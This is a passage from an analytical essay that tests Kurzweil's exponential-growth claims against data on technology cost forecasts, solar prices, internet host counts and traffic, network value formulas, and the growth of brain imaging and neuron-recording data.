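The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but they were larger than it predicts. One reason is that the shocks are not independent, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this persistence and set it to 0.63, the value that best matched the observed errors. This roughly doubles the expected squared error and, in the ten-year example above, widens the band from a factor of 2 to about 2.4.

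This adjustment makes the ranges more realistic but weakens the test, because the researchers set the parameter using the same errors they wanted to explain. Estimates from the individual technologies averaged about 0.25, which was too low to account for the errors. The larger value may therefore compensate for something the model leaves out, such as changes in the underlying trend.

On average, using more data to estimate the trend improved the forecasts, at least up to 16 years of data, which suggests that rates of improvement are fairly stable. Koomey's law of energy efficiency is an exception, because the long record obscured a slowdown that had already begun.

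There was also evidence that progress tended to be slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead, though it came from fewer forecasts and fewer technologies. Up to 11 years ahead, the bias was too small to distinguish from chance.

### The solar-panel forecast

In 2013 a solar panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and prices had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. Farmer and Lafond used those 33 years of price changes, a volatility of 0.15 and the adjustment for persistence to forecast prices up to 2030. They expected prices to keep falling at the same rate, but estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

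Their formula gives a median price of about $0.25 per watt for 2025. Adjusted for inflation of roughly 36 per cent since 2013, that is $0.34 in 2025 dollars, with a one-standard-error band from $0.15 to $0.76. For 2026, the median is $0.30 and the band is $0.13 to $0.72.

Dardour and colleagues give European prices for several types of solar panel, also in 2025 dollars. Bifacial panels, which collect light on both sides and have about two-thirds of the market, cost $0.27 per watt in 2025. Panels sold as "high efficiency" cost $0.15. In the first quarter of 2026, prices ranged from $0.07 for the cheapest category to $0.25 for bifacial panels.

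The forecast was close for the most common type of panel but too high for the cheapest. At $0.07, the cheapest panels are outside the one-standard-error band but inside the 95 per cent range, which extends down to about $0.05. The comparison is approximate because Farmer and Lafond used average selling prices from market research firms, while the recent figures are European prices by type. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), which tracks prices back to 1975, combines three sources for the same reason.

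The latest prices also exaggerate technical progress. Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories, and competition pushed them to sell panels near or below cost. Selling at a loss can lower prices for a while, but it can't keep cutting them by another 10 per cent every year. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* describes prices as relatively stable between 2025 and early 2026, after the steep fall since 2022.

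The cost of solar electricity has followed a different path from the price of panels. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, with expected errors of about a factor of two for 2020 and five for 2030. They noted that electricity from large plants costs about two-thirds as much. If the forecast was in 2009 dollars, it implies about 6 cents for a large plant in 2020 and 3.4 cents in 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Dardour and colleagues report actual averages of 6.1 and 4.4 cents for those years.

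The 2020 forecast was almost exactly right, but costs then fell more slowly than expected, even though panels became cheaper than forecast. Panels and inverters (the devices that convert their output for the grid) now make up only about a third of the cost of installing a large system. In China, which builds the most solar capacity, higher financing costs also offset the savings on equipment in 2025.

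Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation of solar production did much worse. If solar energy had kept growing by 42.5 per cent a year, it would have supplied 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use. Farmer and Lafond had offered the figure as a simple extrapolation and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. This is a problem for long-range forecasts that use Wright's law, because they predict cost from a forecast of production, and errors in that forecast carry over to cost.

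### Models against experts

Trend forecasts have many faults, but they have been more accurate than the main alternative, asking experts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They collected forecasts experts had made in various years, generated others from Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law using data from before each forecast, and checked both sets against costs in 2019. The models' middle estimates were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs more often.

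In forecasts for 2030, experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did, so they appeared more certain despite their poorer record. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80 per cent fall in costs in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that much. Experts have also underestimated costs. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were about a third of the actual cost.

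Both experts and models underestimated progress in almost all six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because government policies and market changes transformed the energy sector. In Farmer and Lafond's long-range hindcasts, by contrast, progress was slower than forecast. The energy study covers a few technologies in a period of unusually strong political support, and the hindcasts cover mostly industrial chemicals from an earlier period. Together they give no general reason to shift a trend forecast up or down.

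New technologies lack the cost data that forecasting models need. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2026 paper, describes a compromise by Sievert and colleagues in which experts judge how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising, and a model based on older technologies with similar features forecasts the cost. When the researchers tried this on wind and two kinds of solar power, 83 to 100 per cent of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. The test covered only three technologies, all of which were already known to be successful.

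### Survivors

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear power. They chose which to drop using each technology's whole record, including the years they then used to test the hindcasts. The cost of nuclear power rose sharply, but someone forecasting it in the early years could not have known to leave it out. The hindcasts therefore measure how well trends predict the costs of technologies that did go on to improve.

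Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis after removing half the technologies at random and got similar results. This suggests that the results don't depend heavily on any single technology, but the test would not detect a bias that all of them share.

Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production, though they did not require costs to fall. This rule excludes a product that fails after three years. These databases also consist largely of published cost curves, and researchers are more likely to publish a curve for a technology that improved steadily. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their data probably have "a strong sample bias".

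Farmer and Lafond's sample is also unusual because 39 of its 53 technologies are chemicals and metals. Many of these records come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of the chemical industry's main raw material. Hindcasts that continued through the 1970s would probably have had larger errors.

### Breaks in the trend

The error formula allows for random shocks and for a poor estimate of the drift, but it assumes that the drift itself doesn't change. Breaks in the historical data made the measured errors larger, so the adjusted ranges make some allowance for breaks of that size and frequency. The ranges can't be used to predict which technology is about to have a break, so they would have given no special warning about clock speeds in 2004.

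*The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the cost of reading DNA, explains long exponential trends the way Kurzweil does, as a succession of S-curves. If that is right, the past slope of a trend reflects the innovations that arrived, so no method that uses only the trend can show whether engineers have another one ready.

### Cheaper units and new abilities

All these tests involve predicting the cost of a unit, such as a transistor, a tonne of ammonia or a watt of solar capacity. The unit itself can improve over time, so a cost trend can leave out much of the progress. A transistor in a modern chip is far faster than one sold separately in the 1960s, and televisions are much better than they used to be.

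An accurate cost forecast can also leave out other obstacles to using the technology. Farmer and Lafond's forecast correctly indicated that solar panels would become very cheap, but panels produce nothing at night, so using more solar power depends on the cost of storage. Similarly, an accurate forecast of computation per dollar would not show whether anyone can write the software for a human-level machine, and none of these hindcasts tested forecasts of that kind.

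## What does the growth in networked computers show?

The forecasts tested so far concerned the cost of a technology. Kurzweil also charts the number of computers connected to the internet, which measures how widely people use a technology. This number doubled about every 11 months in the 1980s, faster than computation per dollar ever did for long. Growth then slowed, and by the 2010s the count had almost stopped rising, partly because it no longer included new machines.

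Kurzweil plotted the number of internet hosts on both an ordinary and a logarithmic scale. The ordinary chart looks almost flat until the mid-1990s and then rises sharply, while the logarithmic chart climbs steadily from the start. He concluded that the internet's explosion "was perfectly predictable from the Exponential Chart". Lottor (1992), in *Internet Growth (1981-1991)*, had already charted host counts both ways when there were only 727,000 hosts, so the information was available before the sharp rise.

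### From 213 hosts to a billion

| Date | Hosts | Average doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| August 1981 | 213 | – |
| October 1992 | 1,136,000 | 11 months |
| January 2000 | 72.4 million | 14.5 months |
| January 2005 | 317.6 million | 28 months |
| January 2019 | About 1.01 billion | 8.4 years |

The first figure comes from Lottor and the second from Zakon's *Hobbes' Internet Timeline* (1997). The other three come from Computerworld's *Internet host numbers top 72 million* (2000), InternetNews' *The Ever-Expanding Web* (2005) and Statista's *Number of worldwide internet hosts in the domain name system (DNS)* (2019). All five originate in one long-running survey, which the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), a non-profit organisation, managed from 1994.

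Extrapolating the early growth in the number of hosts gave a reasonable forecast six years ahead but a poor one eleven years ahead. The count had doubled every 10.4 months since 1981, reaching 80,000 in January 1989. Extending that trend gives 9.7 million hosts for January 1995, 1.7 times the corrected count of 5.8 million, though few people in 1989 expected anything like millions. For January 2000, the same trend gives 527 million, seven times the actual number.

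Kurzweil's illustration hides this slowdown because it gives two years each for the rise from 20,000 to 80,000 hosts and the rise from 20 million to 80 million. Interpolation between the survey's results, including the corrected ones in UT Austin's *Internet growth*, gives about 16 months for the first rise and about 40 for the second. The growth rate had already fallen considerably when he published his chart in 2001.

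The host count also didn't show what people would do with the machines. The web had one site at the end of 1990 and about 10,000 four years later. A forecaster in 1989 could have expected millions of connected computers without foreseeing the web, which made the public notice the internet.

### How the survey counted

Computers on the internet find each other by numerical addresses. The domain name system (DNS) is a directory that matches these addresses to names such as example.com. The survey counted a host wherever it found a name with an address. Counting hosts was simple in the early 1980s because administrators registered practically every host in one central table.

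When DNS replaced the table, Lottor used a program called ZONE. It started from a list of top-level domains, such as .com and .edu, and requested complete lists of names from the computers responsible for each domain. When a list included further domains, the program requested their lists too, until it found no new ones. Bugs in early DNS software kept the data incomplete until about 1988. The count rose from 5,089 in November 1986 to 28,174 in December 1987, but some of the increase probably reflects better counting.

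ZONE depended on organisations letting it download their lists. In January 1992 it failed to get them from about 800 of 17,000 domains, so Lottor treated the result as a minimum. Organisations then began to block the downloads. According to ISC's *About the Internet Domain Survey*, the July 1997 survey could read only 75 per cent of the domains it discovered. ISC corrected for this by dividing the raw count of 19.5 million hosts by 0.75, which gives 26.1 million. This assumes that blocked domains had as many hosts, on average, as the others. If large companies were more likely to block downloads, the correction is too small.

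In January 1998 the survey switched from collecting names and looking up their addresses to going through addresses and looking up the name of each in DNS. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so ISC first identified the blocks that organisations had set up in DNS. That left 223 million addresses to check, which took eight days.

A reader who misses the change of method can badly overestimate growth that year. UC Irvine's *Some Statistics from Network Wizards* describes the January 1998 figures as double those of January 1997. The raw host count rose from 16.1 million to 29.7 million, but measured from the corrected 1997 figure of 21.8 million, the increase was only 36 per cent.

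Neither method could confirm that a machine existed. Of the 29.7 million hosts in January 1998, only 5.3 million answered a "ping", a short message asking a computer to respond. Some of the others were presumably switched off or set to ignore such messages. One machine could also count as several hosts if it ran several websites with their own addresses. ISC defended the survey as a guide to growth, saying that "whatever those numbers measure, they measure the same thing every time". But the relation between addresses and machines changed over time, so the numbers did not consistently measure the same thing.

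### Did growth slow, or did the measure fail?

The survey covered only addresses in the internet's older format, IPv4, which has room for 4.3 billion. Engineers completed the first full specification of a much larger format, IPv6, in 1998, according to *The IPv6 transition* (2024) by APNIC, which distributes addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. APNIC also notes that the pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out more than a decade ago and that the internet still relies largely on IPv4.

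The internet can grow faster than the number of IPv4 addresses in use because machines can share an address. A home router connects a whole household through one public address, and a mobile operator can put many customers behind one. ISC's *Internet Domain Survey* could not detect the machines on these private networks, or any machine that had only an IPv6 address. Its last results are for January 2019. ISC then retired the survey because it considered the results increasingly misleading. It wrote that growth in IPv4 addresses was slowing but growth of the internet was not.

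Independent data support ISC's explanation for the final years. *All Quiet in the IPv4 Internet?* (Richter, 2016) draws on the server logs of a large content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of websites' material close to their users. Richter and his colleagues counted the IPv4 addresses that fetched something from the network each month. The number rose from late 2007 until early 2014 and then abruptly levelled off, even though the internet kept growing. *Beyond Counting* (2016), the research paper behind the article, reports from the same logs that the number of active IPv6 addresses continued to rise.

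But the growth rate had fallen long before addresses ran short. The host count rose by 67 per cent in 1999, 51 per cent in 2000, 34 per cent in 2001 and 16.5 per cent in 2002. Growth recovered to about 36 per cent in each of the next two years, so the slowdown up to early 2003 did not mean that the internet was nearly full. By 2012 there were about 904 million hosts, a doubling time of just under five years since 2005. The count then rose by only 12 per cent up to 2019.

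Most of the lengthening from 11 months to nearly five years therefore came before or around February 2011, when the central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out. In Richter's data, too, the percentage growth rate was already falling, because the number of active addresses grew almost perfectly linearly until 2014, with a similar number added each year.

Growth in hosts really did slow, and later the host count became unreliable as a measure. The 8.4-year doubling time in the table reflects both effects, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how fast the internet was growing. Address sharing was already common in homes and offices by the early 2000s, so it may also explain some of the earlier slowdown. But growth in the number of internet users, which address sharing doesn't affect, slowed too.

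### Users, devices and traffic

The number of people online reached one billion in late 2005 and two billion in late 2011. *Facts and Figures*, a report by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, puts the number at about 6 billion in 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's population. The number took six years to double from one billion to two, and its average doubling time since then has been almost nine years. It cannot double again, because there are only about 8 billion people.

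Connected devices have no such obvious ceiling, since one person can own dozens and a factory can install thousands. They are also much harder to count. For around the start of 2015, CircleID's *Addressing 2014 and then there were 2* (2015) gives estimates of 4 billion devices from the research company Gartner and 14 billion from the network equipment maker Cisco, which used a very broad definition. In 2011 Cisco had forecast 25 billion for 2015 and 50 billion for 2020.

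More recently, the market research firm IoT Analytics estimated 21 billion connected devices by the end of 2025, excluding phones and computers. That was 14 per cent more than a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of just over five years. At that rate, the difference between Gartner's and Cisco's figures for 2015 equals almost ten years of growth, so a forecaster who combined estimates from different firms could produce nearly any trend.

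Data traffic still grows faster than the number of users or devices, though much more slowly than it once did. Ericsson, which makes equipment for mobile networks, reported that mobile data traffic rose by 82 per cent in the year to early 2019 and by about 20 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025. The doubling time therefore lengthened from 14 months to nearly four years. Cloudflare, which delivers content for millions of websites, reported that traffic grew by 19 per cent in 2025.

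Traffic is the number of users multiplied by the hours each spends online and the data used per hour. The number of users and their hours online have limits, but data per hour can keep growing as video gets sharper and machines exchange more data without anyone watching, provided that sending data keeps getting cheaper. Devices and traffic both still grow by a substantial percentage each year, so they look exponential over a few years, but mobile traffic's growth rate has fallen, so the trend is no longer one steady exponential.

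### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, executives, investors and government officials repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. A 1998 US Department of Commerce report included it. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratories, and his colleague Kerry Coffman checked the claim against the traffic that network operators carried, and found that traffic was roughly doubling every year.

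If traffic had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown by a factor of about 12.5 each year, and about 25,000 over the four years from the end of 1996 to the end of 2000. Odlyzko estimates that traffic on the main long-distance networks in the United States grew from about 1,500 terabytes a month to between 20,000 and 35,000 over the same period, a factor of 13 to 23.

The claim had briefly been true. On the same estimates, monthly traffic rose from 16 terabytes at the end of 1994 to 1,500 two years later, doubling about every 110 days. During that period, the web first reached a mass audience and commercial networks replaced the one the US government had funded. Growth then returned to roughly its earlier rate, but people kept repeating the faster figure. Odlyzko traced much of its spread to UUNET, an internet provider owned by the telephone company WorldCom.

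Telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use, and Odlyzko argues that the false growth rate helped inflate the investment bubble that funded it. Many of these companies failed when the expected traffic did not arrive, and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Traffic was growing exponentially throughout, faster than transistor counts, but investors could still lose everything by overestimating its rate of growth.

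### What is a larger network worth?

Some people argue for acceleration by inferring a network's value from its size. Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet networking standard, pointed out that n users can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If every possible connection is worth the same, a network's value grows roughly as n², so doubling the number of users would roughly quadruple the value.

Bob Briscoe, Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly disputed this in 2006, because most people have no use for most connections. They proposed n log n instead, and one of their arguments runs as follows:

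1. Rank a user's possible contacts from the most to the least valuable.
2. Suppose the second is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Many rankings, such as the frequency of words in a language, roughly follow this pattern.
3. The value of the network to one user is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1), which is close to the natural logarithm of n for large n.
4. Adding up all n users gives about n log n.

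With this formula, going from one million users to two million makes a network 2.1 times as valuable, compared with four times under Metcalfe's.

They also considered what happens when two networks connect. Under Metcalfe's formula, a network of 1 million users and one of 100,000 gain the same total value by connecting, so the larger network's operator should be willing to connect for free. Under n log n, the smaller network gains about two and a half times as much as the larger. This fits the fact that large internet providers often charge small ones for a connection, although bargaining power could also explain it.

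Direct evidence is thin because nobody can observe a network's value. In 2013 Metcalfe used Facebook's revenue as a substitute and found that it fitted n² well over the company's first decade. Zhang, Liu and Xu found the same in 2015 for Facebook and the Chinese company Tencent, and n² fitted better than n log n. But revenue also depends on how well a company sells advertising. From 2012 to 2017, Facebook's monthly users doubled from about 1.06 billion to 2.13 billion, while its revenue rose eightfold, from $5.1 billion to $40.7 billion. Revenue would have risen fourfold under Metcalfe's n² formula and 2.1-fold under n log n. Part of the extra revenue came from Facebook's purchase of Instagram and part from better advertising on phones. A good fit to revenue in one period therefore doesn't establish how a network's value depends on its size.

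Kurzweil uses a network formula in the appendix to his 2005 book. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he calls Metcalfe's n² "overstated" and prefers n log n, because doubling the size of the internet does not double its value to him. He then adds a similar term to his equation for the growth of knowledge, W:

dW/dt = W + W ln W

The second term makes the growth rate rise with knowledge, which produces a double exponential. (The solution he prints, W = exp(e^t), leaves out the first term. The full solution is W = exp(Ce^t − 1), where C is a constant, and has the same shape.)

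The formula does not justify the equation. In n log n, n is the number of users and the result is the value they get. Kurzweil replaces users with knowledge about computers, and value with the speed at which that knowledge grows, but offers no data for either substitution. The formula also does not produce double-exponential growth by itself. If the number of users doubles every year, n² doubles every six months, which is still ordinary exponential growth, and n log n grows only slightly faster than n. Once nearly everyone has joined, new users can add little to either value.

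### Adoption and improvement

Host and user counts measure adoption, or how widely a technology has spread, while computation per dollar measures improvement in the technology itself. Kurzweil presents both as examples of one law, and they affect each other, since cheaper computers attract more users, whose spending pays for better chips. But adoption usually follows an S-curve, slowing as fewer people are left to adopt the technology, while improvement can continue after everyone has it.

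Population size makes the end of an adoption trend easier to foresee. In October 1992 there were 1.1 million hosts and about 5.5 billion people. If hosts had doubled every 11 months, there would have been one for every person by late 2003. Reaching ten hosts per person would have taken only three more years. A forecaster in 1992 could therefore be almost certain that growth would slow within about 15 years, without knowing anything about IPv4 addresses. No similar calculation gives a date when growth in computation per dollar must slow, because the known physical limits are so distant.

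Kurzweil also cites adoption speed as evidence that the pace of change is rising, since the web spread through the US population much faster than the telephone had. Telephone companies had to run a wire to each home, whereas many of the web's first users already had a telephone line and a computer and needed only a modem and some software. The comparison supports his idea that new technologies build on old ones, but inventions can spread faster this way even if people invent no more than before.

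## What does the growth in brain imaging data show?

Data about the brain has grown exponentially for decades, but most measures of it double every two to seven years, rather than every year as Kurzweil claimed. His forecast of human-level machines depends on this trend because he expected engineers to develop the software largely by copying the brain's design.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil describes how this would work:

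1. Scanners record the neurons (nerve cells) in one region of the brain and the connections between them.
2. Researchers work out what calculation the region performs and express it as a mathematical model.
3. Engineers refine the model and run it on circuits millions of times faster than neurons.

He did not think engineers would have to copy every connection in the brain. By his estimate, a full description of one brain takes thousands of trillions of bytes, but the genome that directs its growth contains only about 100 million bytes once repetitions are removed. He concluded that the basic design must be fairly compact, although a compact design can still be hard to work out from the finished brain. His main example was Lloyd Watts's model of five parallel pathways in the human hearing system, which Watts used to pick out one speaker from background noise.

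Kurzweil expected complete maps of the brain's neurons and connections in the 2020s. In a 2005 interview that Econlib (2005) quotes, he called it "conservative" to expect effective models of the brain by the mid-2020s. He expected the most detailed scans to come from robots the size of blood cells travelling through the brain's capillaries. In 2001 he predicted such robots by about 2030, and in his 2005 book he changed this to the 2020s. No laboratory has yet scanned a brain this way.

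### Scanner resolution

A scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels, the three-dimensional version of pixels. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil says that the resolution of noninvasive scanners doubles about every twelve months "per unit volume". Doubling the number of voxels in the same space makes each one only 21 per cent narrower, so at this rate the width of a voxel halves every three years and falls tenfold in a decade.

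*Resolution of Noninvasive Brain Scanning* lists three sources for the book's chart of this trend: a 1990 book by the economist Manuel Trajtenberg on CT scanners, the head of the company Neuromed, and a 2000 paper on an experimental magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) machine. CT uses X-rays and MRI uses magnetic fields and radio waves, so the chart combines two technologies, much as Kurzweil's computing chart combines relays and transistors. The MRI paper describes images about 2,000 pixels across. If one is 20 centimetres wide, each pixel is about 0.1 millimetres wide.

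Those images show the brain's anatomy. To observe its activity, researchers mostly use functional MRI (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen near active neurons. Kurzweil put fMRI's resolution at one to three millimetres and acknowledged that this was too coarse to show individual neurons or to copy the brain's design.

If voxels one millimetre wide in 2005 had followed Kurzweil's trend, they would have been about 0.012 millimetres wide by 2024, roughly the width of a neuron's cell body. In 2024 French researchers published the first human brain images from an 11.7-tesla scanner, the most powerful yet used on people. The pixels were 0.2 millimetres wide, in slices one millimetre thick, so each voxel had 1/25 of the volume of a one-millimetre cube. Halving the volume every year for 19 years would have reduced it to 1/524,000. This comparison favours Kurzweil, because it sets an anatomical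 scan from a record-breaking machine against ordinary fMRI from 2005.

Progress in fMRI has also been slower than he claimed. According to *How Big Data and High-performance Computing Drive Brain Science*, voxels shrank from 5 to 1 cubic millimetres, which is just over two doublings in resolution. Even if those figures are meant as widths of 5 and 1 millimetres, they amount to only seven doublings in about two decades.

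MRI resolution is hard to improve because the signal from a voxel is proportional to its volume, so halving the voxel's width leaves an eighth of the signal. Longer scans reduce noise, but only by the square root of the scanning time. Making up for the lost signal therefore takes a scan 64 times as long, which turns ten minutes into more than ten hours. Stronger magnets help, but moving from a standard 3-tesla hospital scanner to 11.7 tesla adds roughly enough signal to halve the width once.

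Kurzweil's own figures also changed. Fehlinger quoted a magazine article from 2000 in which scanning speed doubled every 26 months and resolution every 12, and another member of the same mailing list wrote to ask Kurzweil for evidence. In a 2003 talk, which Ridley reported in *Future to bring nanobots, expanded intelligence*, Kurzweil said that image reconstruction doubled every 18 months. By 2005 he was telling interviewers that spatial and temporal resolution doubled every year and, according to Computerwoche, that the amount of brain data did too. These are different quantities, so they need not all grow at the same rate.

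### How much data does a study collect?

The best-known estimate of data growth comes from Van Horn and Toga, two neuroscientists who ran a large archive of brain scans. In *Human neuroimaging as a “Big Data” science* (2013), they examined fMRI articles in the journal *NeuroImage* and found that the data collected per study had doubled about every 26 months since 1995. They projected an average of more than 20 gigabytes of unprocessed data per study by 2015. At that doubling rate, the average in 1995 would have been about 33 megabytes.

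Van Horn and Toga's evidence is thin. They describe their sample only as "representative issues" of one journal, without saying how they chose the issues or how many articles they read. A few very large projects can also raise an average while most studies stay small. *Neuroinformatics challenges to the structural, connectomic, functional and electrophysiological multimodal imaging*, a 2014 paper on brain injury, repeats both figures, but it takes them from Van Horn and Toga and so does not confirm them.

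The trend, extended to 2026, gives about 680 gigabytes per study. Whether that is realistic depends on how a study scans people. The Human Connectome Project, which scanned about 1,200 young adults in the 2010s, scanned each person's brain at rest for about an hour, taking an image every 0.72 seconds with two-millimetre voxels. At two bytes per voxel, that is about 6.5 gigabytes per person, so 55 people would produce about 360 gigabytes. With half-hour scans, an image every two seconds and three-millimetre voxels, the same 55 people would produce about 16 gigabytes.

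The largest brain imaging studies have grown much more than typical ones. UK Biobank, a British health study, scanned its 100,000th participant in 2025. *Statistical Learning Methods for Neuroimaging Data Analysis with Applications* reports that most studies 30 years ago included several dozen people, while several recent ones included more than 10,000. *Dataset Growth in Medical Image Analysis Research* found that, in one conference series, the median number of people in MRI papers rose from 26 in 2011–2014 to 55.5 in 2015–2018, a rate of doubling about every 3.7 years.

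### Where the extra data comes from

The size of an fMRI dataset is a product:

data = people × images per person × voxels per image × bytes per voxel × copies kept

Finer resolution has the largest effect because a voxel has three dimensions. If each voxel becomes half as wide, twice as many fit along each side of the image, so the number of voxels rises by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The table shows how several modest changes combine.

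| Change | Effect on stored data | What researchers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels 2 millimetres wide instead of 4 | 8 times as much | Finer detail |
| An image every second instead of every four | 4 times as much | Finer timing, although blood flow takes several seconds to respond to neurons |
| 55 people instead of 26 | 2.1 times as much | More reliable results |
| A processed copy kept beside the original | 2 times as much | Convenience, but no new measurements |

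Together these changes multiply the data by about 135, or seven doublings, but each voxel still covers more than 100,000 neurons. Van Horn and Toga report similar gains in sampling. Researchers took one image of the brain every four seconds in the first fMRI studies and one every two seconds in the mid-2000s, and by 2010 scanners could take several per second. In diffusion imaging, which traces bundles of nerve fibres from the movement of water, researchers went from measuring 6 directions to as many as 512.

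Researchers also reuse scans. *Artificial intelligence and Big Data in neurology* mentions a study that pooled 123,984 MRI scans to chart how the brain changes over a lifetime. Most came from earlier projects, so adding up the data reported in published studies would count many scans more than once. Pooling still has scientific value, because a larger sample can cast doubt on an earlier finding. The same article describes an analysis of 3,317 people that failed to reproduce results from a sample about one-twelfth the size, 272 people, which researchers had previously considered large.

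### Does brain data outgrow Moore's law?

Toga and Dinov (2015) say in *Sharing big biomedical data* that imaging and genomic data grow significantly faster than the number of transistors on a chip. They call this growth Kryder's law, a name usually given to the growth in hard disk density. *Back to the future* (2025) reports that the volume of data doubles every 12 to 14 months and computing power every 18 months.

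Van Horn and Toga, however, estimate that brain imaging data doubles every 26 months. That is growth of 38 per cent a year, slightly slower than the 41 per cent a year of Moore's law if it means doubling every two years. Toga co-wrote both papers.

Both claims could be true if the number of studies grew quickly enough. For total imaging data to double every 12 to 14 months while data per study doubles every 26 months, the number of studies would have to rise by 32 to 45 per cent a year. Even the lower rate means twelve times as many studies after nine years. Neuroscience as a whole did not grow that fast. *The Changing Landscape of Neuroscience Research, 2006–2015* found that a straight line fit the number of publications slightly better than an exponential curve did, which could not have happened if publications had risen exponentially to twelve times their original number. Genomic data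 probably accounts for much of the faster combined growth, since the cost of reading DNA fell very quickly in those years. Charting the two kinds of data together hides the slower growth in imaging.

Archives do not give a clean measure either. In 2013 the archive at Toga's laboratory held more than 14,000 sets of images in 130 terabytes and was adding about 400 sets a month. At that rate, the number of sets would double in 35 months. A year later, Dinov, Petrosyan and colleagues (2014) reported in *High-throughput neuroimaging-genetics computational infrastructure* that the institute had 2.4 petabytes (2,400 terabytes) of usable storage, and the Keck School of Medicine of USC later put its stored data at four petabytes. Storage capacity includes empty space, and stored data includes genetic data and the results of processing, so neither figure shows how quickly scanners produce new images.

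### Recording neurons one by one

Kurzweil's plan requires measurements of individual neurons, which MRI cannot provide. Researchers get them from animals, and occasionally from surgical patients, by inserting fine electrodes that detect each neuron's electrical pulses. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed five decades of such experiments and found that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled every 7.4 years. *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) credits them with foreseeing the volumes of data that laboratories now struggle to organise.

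Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter, but they depend on the statistical model. The neuroscience blog xcorr refitted the trend with data that Urai and colleagues published in 2021, and Stevenson then repeated the analysis.

| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 7.4 years |
| Stevenson's later update | 6 years |
| xcorr, constant growth rate | 4.5 years |
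| xcorr, rising growth rate | 3.6 years at the end of the data |
| Stevenson's reanalysis | 4.5 to 5.6 years |
| xcorr, optical recordings only | Just under 2 years |

A standard straight-line fit on a logarithmic chart gives every experiment equal weight. The method behind xcorr's 4.5-year figure gives more weight to large counts, which are mostly recent, so it produces a shorter doubling time if growth has sped up. The model with a rising growth rate fits even better, which xcorr takes as a sign that progress is accelerating. A single improvement in equipment could produce the same pattern, as the jump in computation per dollar did in the 1940s. One candidate is Neuropixels, a silicon probe with almost a thousand recording sites that researchers introduced in 2017. The Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, a web page that collects new records, still gives the long-run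 doubling time as about seven years.

These differences in doubling time lead to very different long-term forecasts. On a Delft University of Technology weblog, Yongjia calculated that at the 2011 rate, recording all of the roughly 100 billion neurons in a human brain would take 220 years. Getting there from about 100 neurons requires 30 doublings, so it would take 108 years at 3.6 years per doubling and 60 years at two. None of these figures includes the effect of the damage that billions of electrodes would do to a brain.

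Optical recording improves faster because it benefits from cheap sensors developed for phones and telecommunications. Researchers make neurons glow when they are active and film them through a microscope. In a 2003 letter to sceptical editors at *Scientific American*, reprinted as *Planning A Head*, Kurzweil cited an optical system under development that would follow up to 1,000 neurons at once. In 2021 a team at Rockefeller University filmed about a million neurons in the cortex (outer layer) of a mouse's brain. But the team captured only about two images per second, while the system Kurzweil cited was supposed to resolve less than a thousandth of a second. Light also scatters in brain tissue, which limits how deep a microscope can image.

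### Wiring maps

Some researchers map the connections between neurons instead of recording their activity. They cut a dead brain into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from one slice to the next. The result is a wiring map, or connectome.

| Map | Year published | Neurons | Synapses (connections) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans* | 1986 | 302 | About 7,000 |
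| Brain of a fruit fly larva | 2023 | 3,016 | 548,000 |
| Brain of an adult female fruit fly | 2024 | About 139,000 | More than 50 million |
| One cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | 2025 | About 84,000 | 523 million |

Later in 2025, another team released a map of an adult male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons. It covers the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord as well as the brain, so it is not directly comparable with the 2024 map.

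The number of neurons in complete maps doubled every 4.3 years on average from the worm to the adult fly brain, but the growth was very uneven. The first complete insect brain map came 37 years after the worm's, and the adult fly's followed only a year later with 46 times as many neurons. A forecast based on complete maps would therefore have depended heavily on the years used, since there was little progress to see in 2020 and a 46-fold increase between 2023 and 2024.

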